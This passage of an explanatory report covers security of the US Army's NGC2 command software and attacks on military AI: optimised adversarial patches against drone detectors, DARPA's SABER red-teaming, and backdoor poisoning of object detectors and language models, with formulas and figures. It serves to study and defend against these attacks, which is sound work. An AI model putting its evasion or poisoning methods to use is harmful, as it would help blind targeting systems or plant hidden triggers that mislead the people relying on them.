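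An application poses a risk that an outside website does not, because it already runs inside the network. If a mapping program mishandles a malformed file and lets an attacker run commands, the attacker gains whatever access the program has. On a platform with weak internal access controls, that might include data from every other application. A dishonest supplier could put harmful code in an update without needing a flaw to exploit.

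### What the Army and the companies say they repaired

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but that statement does not cover the other companies' applications.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place. In an interview on 3 October 2025, he told Stone that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, but that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities. The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, is stronger than his account. A mitigation can also reduce a risk without fixing the flaw, for example by cutting a faulty program off from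 sensitive data.

These replies don't cover how NGC2 now limits each account or what it logs. More detail is public about applications. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army also turned away vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

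That quarantine is the best public sign of a real fix, because in September 2025 Chiulli had complained that the Army couldn't see what was happening on the platform. But the quarantined item was a program, and an intruder using a stolen login is harder to spot. Code scans also do little against a backdoor in an AI model, because the hidden behaviour is in the model's weights. Attacks on models need separate tests, which are the subject of a Pentagon research programme called SABER.

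The Army also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. They now log in once, and other security controls run in the background. The change is sensible because people look for ways around a login they can't use under fire. But it also makes a tablet more useful to anyone who captures it unlocked, so limits on what each account can do matter more.

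### Two exercises, one of them under heavy attack

In April and May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 across the whole division for the first time, in an exercise in Colorado called Ivy Mass. According to Anduril's account, which MilitaryLeak reposted as *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026), the exercise involved more than 2,500 soldiers' devices, up from about 10 in an earlier exercise, and more than 130 edge computers, which are machines in vehicles and command posts that run the software locally. *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (Ceder, 2026) puts the number of edge computers at over 160, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

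The Army attacked one of its own divisions with 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers. The teams looked for gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*. An Army laboratory also plugged small devices into vehicles' communications systems to imitate the loss of satellite and mobile-phone links without disturbing civilians nearby.

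Partial jamming worked better than complete jamming. When the attackers only slowed the network, soldiers assumed their equipment was faulty and kept troubleshooting instead of switching on the gear that would have detected the jamming. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said this doubt kept units from committing fully to a solution. Similarly, an investigator without logs can't tell an attack from a fault. Developers are working on NGC2 algorithms that should help users tell the two apart.

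Practice seems to have helped soldiers overcome interference. Reports of them doing so rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass, a laboratory team leader says in Feeney's *Emulating the invisible threat* (2026). More jamming would also produce more reports, so the increase doesn't measure skill alone.

The published accounts give much less detail about the hacking. They leave out whether any of the 11 teams got in, what data a successful team could reach, and how long the defenders took to notice. Those results would show directly whether the Army had fixed what Chiulli found.

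During Ivy Mass, soldiers took over software updates from Anduril's staff and could send them to all 2,500 devices from a single interface. The attackers who hacked Viasat's satellite network in 2022 used this kind of central management to disable tens of thousands of modems, so the Army has to guard the administrator accounts that control updates especially well. Soldiers also wrote eight software plug-ins. One soldier used AI coding tools to build a vehicle-maintenance program that writes directly into the Army's logistics system, where a bug or a stolen login could do damage beyond NGC2.

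The prototype's final test took place in July at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. It lasted ten days and involved about 10,000 participants, according to *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026). Connectivity problems temporarily locked some soldiers out of parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Soldiers cooled overheated computers with T-shirts soaked in ice water, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). On 29 July the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized".

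Army organisations or the companies themselves supplied all these results. The Pentagon's independent testing office does not appear to have published anything on NGC2's security. It did report on WIN-T, the Army's earlier battlefield network, whose May 2015 test led the office's director to write that it had improved but still had cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to C4ISRNET (2016). A draft defence bill in December 2025 would have held back half of NGC2's development money until Congress had evidence that the programme worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

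### Field early or approve first

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues that the greater risk is moving too slowly, because the side that finds and strikes targets fastest wins. Ellis told reporters that building the whole system first and then taking it apart for security scans "would take forever." Soldiers also find problems that a laboratory might miss, such as a password nobody can type in gloves. Staying on the old networks in the meantime isn't safe either, given what testers found in WIN-T.

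Some damage, however, is permanent. If an enemy copies a secret plan, a software update won't make it secret again. An early intruder may also leave behind a hidden account that survives the repairs. Access limits are also harder to add late, because the system needs a record of who may see each piece of data, and every application has to apply the rules. With 40 applications, that can mean a lot of rewriting. Chiulli objected partly to leaving access limits until late, and the memo described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

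Fielding a system early makes sense for faults that soldiers notice and engineers can undo, like overheating computers, but much less sense for gaps in access control and logging. Repairing a system in use depends on someone noticing what went wrong, and missing logs prevent that. Ellis objects to leaving every check until the end. The Army could avoid that and still require account limits and protected logs before NGC2 handles real secrets, then improve the rest as soldiers use it.

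Faster approvals would make those logs even more important. Garciga said in October 2025 that the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on might soon receive "continuous authority to operate", which would let it deploy updates more quickly. Under that authority, officials rely on constant monitoring instead of reviewing each new version, so anything the monitoring misses goes unreviewed.

The early prototype had a fallback. In a live-fire exercise that Anduril described in September 2025, crews using the new software fired howitzers alongside crews using the old system. A year later, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to start replacing an older network with NGC2 under a single fielding process, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). As with Maven, replacing the old systems leaves units with fewer fallbacks.

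On 30 September 2026 the Army gave Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, and has committed $162.8 million so far. The first money is for I Corps, whose units in the Pacific may be thousands of miles apart. Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, the corps commander, wants NGC2 throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027. But *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Congress has yet to approve the funds. The Army plans to equip all 11 of its divisions, at two or three a year.

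## Hiding objects from target-recognition software

In an evasion attack, the enemy changes what the drone's camera films. Account limits and logs don't stop this, because they only protect a network against people who log in to it. Researchers have made evasion attacks work many times on a computer, but the attacks are much less reliable outdoors, and nobody has publicly measured their effect in war.

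### The mathematics of evasion

A detection model is a function f that turns an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, into scores for what the image contains. Let y be the correct answer and L the error, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The attacker looks for a change d to the image that makes the error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

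Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. Often no pixel may change by more than ε, which keeps the picture looking normal. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could hide everything by painting the whole image black.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would raise or lower the error. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

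Small changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose the score for "launcher" is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each pixel by 1 per cent of the range from black to white. If every change pushes the score down, it falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes often add up in a similar way.

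A launcher's crew can't use this method directly, because the image doesn't exist until the drone's camera takes it. The crew has to change the launcher itself. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) distinguishes patches, which cover part of an object, from camouflage that changes its whole appearance. A patch's designer isn't bound by the limit in the formula and may choose any colours, but only inside the patch.

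### Designing a patch for outdoor use

A drone may film the launcher from 30 metres or 60, from directly above or from one side, at noon or at dusk. These differences change the pixel values, and a pattern tuned to one exact picture tends to fail as a result. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that a patch that worked in a digital image stopped working when they shrank it to 89.5 per cent of its size.

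Designers deal with this by optimising the average result over many conditions, a method that researchers call expectation over transformation. Let p be the patch, t a set of conditions such as angle, distance and light, and S the detector's confidence that it has found the vehicle. The designer then solves

minimise over p: the average, over images x and conditions t, of S(x with p added under t)

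A computer does this in a loop:

1. Pick a random training image of a vehicle.
2. Pick a random angle, size and brightness, and paste the patch onto the vehicle accordingly.
3. Run the detector and calculate how each colour in the patch affects its confidence.
4. Adjust the patch slightly to lower the confidence, then start again.

Over thousands of rounds, adjustments that help in only one condition tend to cancel out, while those that help in most conditions add up. Suppose pattern A cuts the detector's confidence to zero from one angle but leaves it at 0.9 from nine others, while pattern B cuts it to 0.4 from all ten. The loop favours B because the detector's average confidence is 0.4 with B and 0.81 with A.

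A patch is less effective when it must be printable and work on many vehicles from many views. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested patches against segmentation software, which labels each pixel of an aerial image as vehicle or background. When they designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, the software failed to outline the vehicle properly in all 24. A single patch designed for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58 per cent of the same images, and one that also had to be printable succeeded in 42 per cent. The custom patches also disrupted the labelling of far more of the vehicle beyond their own edges. A picture of a patch hiding a vehicle from the software may therefore show a patch designed for that picture alone.

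Printing also limits the colours a patch can use. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found them about 46 per cent less vivid than specified. The camera also loses detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre patch is only about 36 pixels wide, and any pattern finer than a pixel blurs away.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, handle some of this by adding two penalties to the quantity that the computer minimises:

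highest detection confidence + 0.01 × (unprintable colours) + 2.5 × (abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels)

The second penalty keeps the pattern smooth, and its strength strongly affects how well the patch works. In one series of digital tests, patches designed without it cut the detector's confidence by 33 per cent. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80 per cent, while a very strong one lowered it to 47 per cent because it smoothed the pattern almost to a single colour.

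### What happened in tests from the air

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, an older, widely used detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They knew all its weights, which is the best case for an attacker. In digital images, a patch on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms, from 56 per cent to 6 per cent. A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20 per cent, so most of the loss came from having any pattern on the roof.

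The outdoor tests used paper patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars, filmed from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. The results are ratios of the detector's average confidence with the patch to its confidence without it. On a side street, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 for the roof patches. In a car park, it was 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 for different cars and lighting.

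These ratios measure changes in average confidence, not detection rates. Suppose a detector has an average confidence of 0.9 in a bare car and reports anything above 0.5. A ratio of 0.25 would lower the average to about 0.23, which would hide the car in a typical frame. A ratio of 0.75 would lower it to only about 0.68, so the detector would usually still report the car. Woo and Lee give no outdoor ratio for a random pattern, so it is hard to tell how much the design contributed. They also credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, which suggests the measurements are older than their own paper.

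In digital tests, strips laid on the ground around the car lowered the detector's confidence more than a roof patch did, but they did worse outdoors, with ratios of 0.43 and 0.75. A roof patch stays in place as the car moves, while strips depend on precise placement and on the surrounding ground.

Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while designing a patch doesn't help. Their confidence figures support this, but their precision figures suggest that it helps slightly. The roof patch designed with simulated weather cut precision to 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the patch designed without it.

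Shrestha and colleagues found much weaker effects on detectors. They designed their patch in a simulated city and tested it on 2,534 images of three vehicles not used in the design. With the patch applied, four detectors missed 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles they had found before. An ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1 to 5 per cent, so the adversarial design added at most 2.6 percentage points.

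They then printed the patch, stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match a drone's height. In the 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights, the detector found every vehicle with and without the patch. The patch succeeded only once, at a height below that range.

Even if the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes in 21 attempts, because (1 − 0.133)^21 is about 0.05. That calculation treats the photographs as independent, though they came from only seven camera positions. With seven independent attempts, a true rate of about 35 per cent would give the same 5 per cent chance. The toys also can't reproduce haze, a moving drone or the surface of a full-size vehicle.

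When the segmentation software viewed vehicles from almost directly above, the patch succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. If detectors behave similarly, a patch of this size would mainly help against small attack drones on their final approach and would do little against a reconnaissance drone flying high overhead.

Hartnett and colleagues had the least success. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, mostly from about 120 metres, with patches 1.2 metres square on its roof or on the ground. They tested four versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN. In edited images, their larger patch had cut one version's precision score from 0.45 to zero, but in 22 video sequences from the desert, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

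The patches failed partly because of how they were made. Only one was designed by averaging over changes in size. Scale was also a problem, since a patch designed on satellite images covered the equivalent of 48 metres of ground, about 40 times the width of the printed version. The patches also worked by producing false detections on themselves and drawing attention away from nearby objects, which is a poor way to hide the vehicle underneath. The test shows that a patch that works on a screen can fail completely outdoors, but it is weaker evidence of what a better-prepared attacker could do.

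### From one frame to many

A per-frame detection rate can make a patch look more useful than it is, because a drone films the same vehicle in many frames. Suppose a patch cuts the chance of detection in each frame from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. If ten frames are independent, the chance of missing the vehicle in all of them is 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent. The software then has a 97.2 per cent chance of detecting the vehicle at least once, so the patch seems to give almost no protection.

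In real video, however, a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the frames are not independent. At 25 frames a second, ten frames take 0.4 seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves only 8 metres. The patch and the light stay the same, and the angle barely changes.

Suppose the patch works well on half of all approaches, with a 5 per cent chance of detection per frame, and poorly on the other half, with a 55 per cent chance. The average per frame is still 30 per cent, but the chance of at least one detection in ten frames is now only about 70 per cent, even if frames within an approach are otherwise independent. If all ten frames always give the same result, the chance is 30 per cent.

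A headquarters may also want more than one detection before it acts, because ten frames give ten chances of a false alarm. If the software requires three detections in ten independent frames, the patch reduces the chance of meeting that requirement from almost 100 per cent to about 62 per cent. The drone can recover some of that loss by circling the vehicle to get more varied views.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

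Russia has tried a cruder way of changing what a camera records. Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. By October 2024, Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

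The best-known explanation for why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. At a CSIS discussion in September 2024, she said that when a plane photographed from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as official confirmation of the purpose in its title, but in the quoted remarks Moore was talking about computer-vision models in general and didn't mention missiles. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) more cautiously calls confusing missiles the likely aim.

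The inference is reasonable. When the tyres appeared, Ukraine had Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which use infrared cameras to find their targets at the end of their flight. It had also begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar seeker. Such a seeker can compare what its camera records with images in its memory. Jamming its radio signals doesn't help, because the comparison needs none, but tyres could break up the wing's familiar shape or heat pattern. Some observers instead thought the tyres might give physical protection against drones. Russia has not explained them, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*

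No public measurement shows whether the tyres work. Moore gave no detection rates, and The War Zone had earlier described the tyres' effectiveness as unknown. SlashGear notes that they didn't protect aircraft in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, but attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack. A person watching a drone's video can recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so the raid is weak evidence about whether tyres work against missiles that identify targets by matching images. A proper test would fly the same seeker against aircraft with and without tyres. Ukraine or its allies may have done this, but they have good reason not to publish the result. Photographs prove that Russia used the tyres in war, but their purpose is an inference.

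Moore mentioned the tyres to argue for faster retraining. If an army takes six months to retrain its model, the enemy can undo that work the next day by replacing the tyres with something else. She wanted soldiers who notice a change to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained on them. This would probably defeat the tyres quickly, since a model that has seen enough bombers with tyres should learn to recognise them. But it would also let many more people change the training labels, and an intruder with a stolen account could abuse that access.

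Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, presumably to cause the opposite error and draw weapons to empty ground.

### How much the attacker has to know

Putting tyres on a wing takes no knowledge of the enemy's model, but designing an optimised patch takes a lot. This was a central objection in a December 2022 report from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from AI and found many of them operationally infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much and would often have no practical way to deliver the attack. They concluded that such attacks posed less risk to the Pentagon's systems than academic research implied.

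An army keeps its model's weights secret, so an enemy designer can't calculate the exact gradient. The image size, the drone's height and the confidence at which the software reports a target also matter, and the enemy may not know any of them.

Attackers can partly get round this by designing a patch on a model they have and hoping it also works on the target model. The idea is older than RAND's study, but researchers have kept working on it. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses YOLOv3 to design camouflage for a whole vehicle, then tests it on other detectors as black boxes, meaning the design doesn't use their weights. Similar work now covers soldiers. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable camouflage against drones and reports that it significantly reduced detection rates in tests involving eight detectors, while blending in with the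 surroundings.

This kind of transfer appears possible but hard to predict, judging by the results from Shrestha and colleagues. They designed their patch on two models and tested it on nine others. In one run, the patch raised the failure rate of SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model used in the design, by 12.7 percentage points more than an ordinary decal did. The gain was only 1.7 points on SegFormer-B2, a closely related model, but 59.6 points on DeepLabv3-R101, a segmentation model not used in the design. DeepLabv3 was also unusually easy to disturb, since even the ordinary decal made it fail 17 per cent of the time. An attacker who can't test the enemy's model cannot know which of these results to expect.

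Copying a target-recognition model by repeatedly querying it, known as model extraction, would help an attacker hide objects from it, but an enemy can't query a model inside a military network. The attacker would need to get a copy another way, perhaps from a captured drone. A model may be easier to imitate if the army only lightly retrained a public one.

The knowledge requirement now looks like less of an obstacle than RAND's conclusion implied, at least for an attacker who can accept an unpredictable result. RAND's other main argument, that cheaper and more practical methods are often more effective, still holds up well. A crew that can park its launcher under a net or in a barn gains little from a printed pattern that may stop working at 60 metres. Optimised patterns make more sense when the vehicle has to stay in the open, or when its crew wants people to see it as ordinary while the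 software misses it.

Zhang and colleagues also recommended combining data from different kinds of sensors, and at different resolutions and sampling rates, so that fooling the camera isn't enough. This requires more equipment, which a cheap attack drone may not be able to carry.

### DARPA's tests of complete systems

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked on this problem in its earlier GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which concentrated on defending models and on tools for testing those defences. In March 2025 it invited proposals for SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme that would attack whole military systems under realistic conditions.

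DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can access the model's inner workings. The results may not show how well the attacks would work in a military operation. Patch tests support this, since the same pattern can sharply lower a detector's score on a screen but have no effect when seen from a drone. Laboratory tests can also underestimate an attack's effect, because they usually leave out other things an enemy might do at the same time, such as jamming a link so that the model receives fewer frames.

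SABER is meant to build a red team, a group authorised to attack a system as an enemy would so that its owners can fix it. Its members can use attacks on the model, ordinary hacking, electronic warfare and physical changes such as patches, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work had been "overly focused on the model". He wants the tests to cover the surroundings, sensors, data links and training process as well.

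DARPA's SABER programme covers autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, but not large language models. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the work to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things instead of generating text or pictures. It also counts tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs as a valid attack.

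DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month programme in four stages. The teams spend four months preparing, then nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles in a series of exercises. They repeat this with drones and use the remaining time to write up their methods. The first exercises also provide a baseline for measuring how much the attackers and defenders improve.

So far the public record consists mainly of contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The official notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the award to 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. If the 24 months began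 with BAE's award, the exercises with ground vehicles would run until about March 2027, followed by those with drones.

No results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA may never release the most useful ones, because a list of attacks that work on American vehicles would also help an enemy.

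## Poisoning the training data of a military object detector

Printed patches often fail outdoors, but an attacker who can get falsely labelled pictures of a patch into the detector's training data may be able to plant a backdoor that the patch triggers. In September 2025 researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried this on pictures of military vehicles (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025, *AutoDetect*). They made the detector fail, but only by mislabelling so many pictures that an ordinary test would probably have revealed the problem.

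### How false labels create a backdoor

The TNO team adapted an attack that Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, designed for everyday pictures. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small chessboard pattern, and blends it into some of the training pictures:

new pixel = a × trigger pixel + (1 − a) × old pixel

If a is 0.5, the pattern is half transparent. The attacker also changes the labels of those pictures, for example from "tank" to "truck". Training software then adjusts the detector's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The trigger predicts which tanks are labeled "truck" and their shape doesn't, so the adjustments gradually link the trigger to the wrong label.

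Chan and colleagues tried four versions of the attack on two detectors. They measured how well each version worked, then measured again after training the poisoned detectors further on clean pictures from another collection.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Pictures poisoned | Success rate | Success rate after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | The detector reports an object that isn't there | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
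| Regional misclassification | The object with the trigger gets the wrong class | 30% | 59–88% | about 18% |
| Global misclassification | One trigger changes the class of every object in the picture | 30% | 47–76% | about 14% |
| Object disappearance | The detector misses the object | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

The last column matters to armed forces because developers often start with a detector that someone else trained on public pictures, then train it further on their own pictures. In these tests, this further training removed most of the misclassification but had almost no effect on the phantom objects.

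### Why an accuracy test can miss it

The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of test objects carrying the trigger that the detector gets wrong in the way the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the share of the detector's answers that are correct on test pictures without the trigger.

Suppose an army has 10,000 training pictures, and an attacker adds a trigger to 500 pictures of launchers and relabels them as lorries. The poisoning rate is 5 per cent. After training, the army tests the detector on 2,000 clean pictures and it gets 1,880 right, a clean accuracy of 94 per cent. An unpoisoned detector might have got 1,884 right, a difference too small to make anyone suspect sabotage.

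The attacker then puts the trigger on 400 other pictures of launchers, and the detector labels 360 of them as lorries, an attack success rate of 90 per cent. A larger clean test wouldn't have revealed the attack, because none of its pictures would contain the trigger, and the army can't try every possible pattern. Test pictures from the poisoned archive wouldn't help either, because they would have the same false labels.

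The success rate can also overstate how well an attack works. Suppose the detector labels 20 of those 400 launchers as lorries even without the trigger. The trigger then accounts for only 340 of the errors, or 85 per cent of the pictures. This correction is small here but was crucial in the Dutch experiment.

### The test on military vehicles

Large public collections of military pictures are scarce, so Liezenga and colleagues built their own from online sources. It contains 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They used the global misclassification attack, with "military truck" as the false label. The trigger was a colourful square, 10 to 50 pixels wide, blended into the top-left corner at a strength of 0.8.

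They trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. To measure performance on clean images they used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the detector's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ranges in the table cover the different trigger sizes.

| Images poisoned | Detector | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
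|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | 94.2% | – |
| None | YOLOv10 | 94.9% | – |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 65–77% | 37–50% |

The attack was either weak or easy to spot. Its highest success rate, 52 per cent, came with a fall in YOLOv3's F1 score from 94 to 72 per cent, and any army that tested the detector on correctly labelled pictures would notice the drop.

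Even the 52 per cent is doubtful evidence of a backdoor, because the detectors also mislabelled many clean images as trucks, often at rates similar to or higher than those for images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the false labels, rather than the patch, seemed to be causing the errors. The poisoning had made the detectors less accurate but gave them little control over when the detectors failed.

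The experiment was limited by its small collection of pictures, most of them taken from ground level, whereas armies often need to recognise vehicles from the air. The researchers also added the trigger digitally, so a painted one might fail outdoors, as printed patches often do.

Research on larger civilian datasets also suggests that adding false data is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier work had overstated its success, because a detector can report the same object under both the false class and the true one. In tests of the regional attack on everyday pictures, the detector usually reported the false class but still reported the true one in 45 to 76 per cent of cases. A soldier using such a detector would see a "truck" box and a "tank" box on the same vehicle. Poisoning more of the data often failed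 to fix this or badly reduced accuracy on clean images. There were exceptions, such as traffic signs, where the older attack had a success rate of about 97 per cent against YOLOv5 and the true class remained in only 3 per cent of cases.

Dunnett and colleagues got more consistent results by also changing the training process. For each object with the trigger, they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

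penalty = −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the detector's score for the true class, τ is a threshold and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident in the true class, so training pushes that confidence down. On everyday pictures, the detector then missed about 97 per cent or more of the objects with the trigger. With a blue square on real traffic signs, the attack succeeded between 60 and 85 per cent of the time.

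This attack requires control of the training process, which a contractor or cloud company that trains the model might have, but an outsider who can only plant pictures doesn't. Such outsiders may also find better methods. *DETOUR* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on object detectors that its title calls practical, and compares attacks partly by whether the trigger works from several fields of view.

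### How an autoencoder finds suspicious pictures

Liezenga and colleagues had more success in defence. Their tool, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. The compressed version can't hold every detail, so the network mainly learns patterns that occur in many pictures, such as roads, sky and the edges of vehicles. It rebuilds a strange, colourful square badly because the square doesn't fit those patterns. The difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, called the reconstruction error, therefore tends to be high where the trigger is.

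AutoDetect works in several steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on ordinary pictures. The researchers used a public collection, MS COCO, even when they were checking military images.
2. Run it on a small set of pictures known to be clean. They used 99 for the military collection.
3. Divide each picture into overlapping squares, called slices, and average the error within each one. This gives the normal range of errors.
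4. Do the same with each new picture, and flag it if its worst slice falls far above the normal range.

They measured the results with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two civilian collections. The best existing method they tested on the military pictures scored 0.902 there and much lower on the civilian collections.

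In that test the trigger and the slices were both 25 pixels wide. Smaller triggers are harder to find because AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over each slice, and a 10-pixel trigger covers only 100 of a slice's 625 pixels. If the error is 0.10 on the trigger and 0.01 elsewhere, a trigger that fills the slice produces an average error of 0.10, but a 10-pixel trigger produces only 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.01, or about 0.024. On MS COCO, AutoDetect's score for 10-pixel triggers was 0.503, about what random guessing would give. Reducing the slices to 10 pixels raised it only to 0.632.

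The 10-pixel trigger had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10 at 30 per cent poisoning, although the researchers doubted that such small patches could do much harm. The false labels, rather than the trigger, may have caused this, but the result is not a good reason to ignore small patches.

AutoDetect could still save a lot of checking. On one civilian collection it classified 95 per cent of pictures correctly. Suppose it had the same accuracy on both the poisoned and the clean pictures in the archive of 10,000, of which 500 are poisoned. It would flag 475 of each, so staff would have to examine 950 pictures instead of 10,000. The 25 poisoned pictures it missed would make up about 0.3 per cent of the unflagged archive. Liezenga and colleagues didn't test whether removing flagged pictures stops an attack.

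Chan and colleagues had proposed a different check that runs while the detector is in use. It mixes pieces of clean objects into the area around each detection. Normally this changes the detector's output, but a strong trigger can keep the output almost constant. The check was less accurate than AutoDetect against the global attack, at about 83 per cent, and it needs access to the detector itself. But it can catch a trigger in live video even if nobody found the poisoned training pictures.

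### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Whether 25 leftover pictures matter depends on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of this question in language models in October 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to poison the model at every size tested.

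They trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. They also varied the amount of clean text and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

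They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the resulting text was. An unpoisoned model should continue the passage sensibly either way. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

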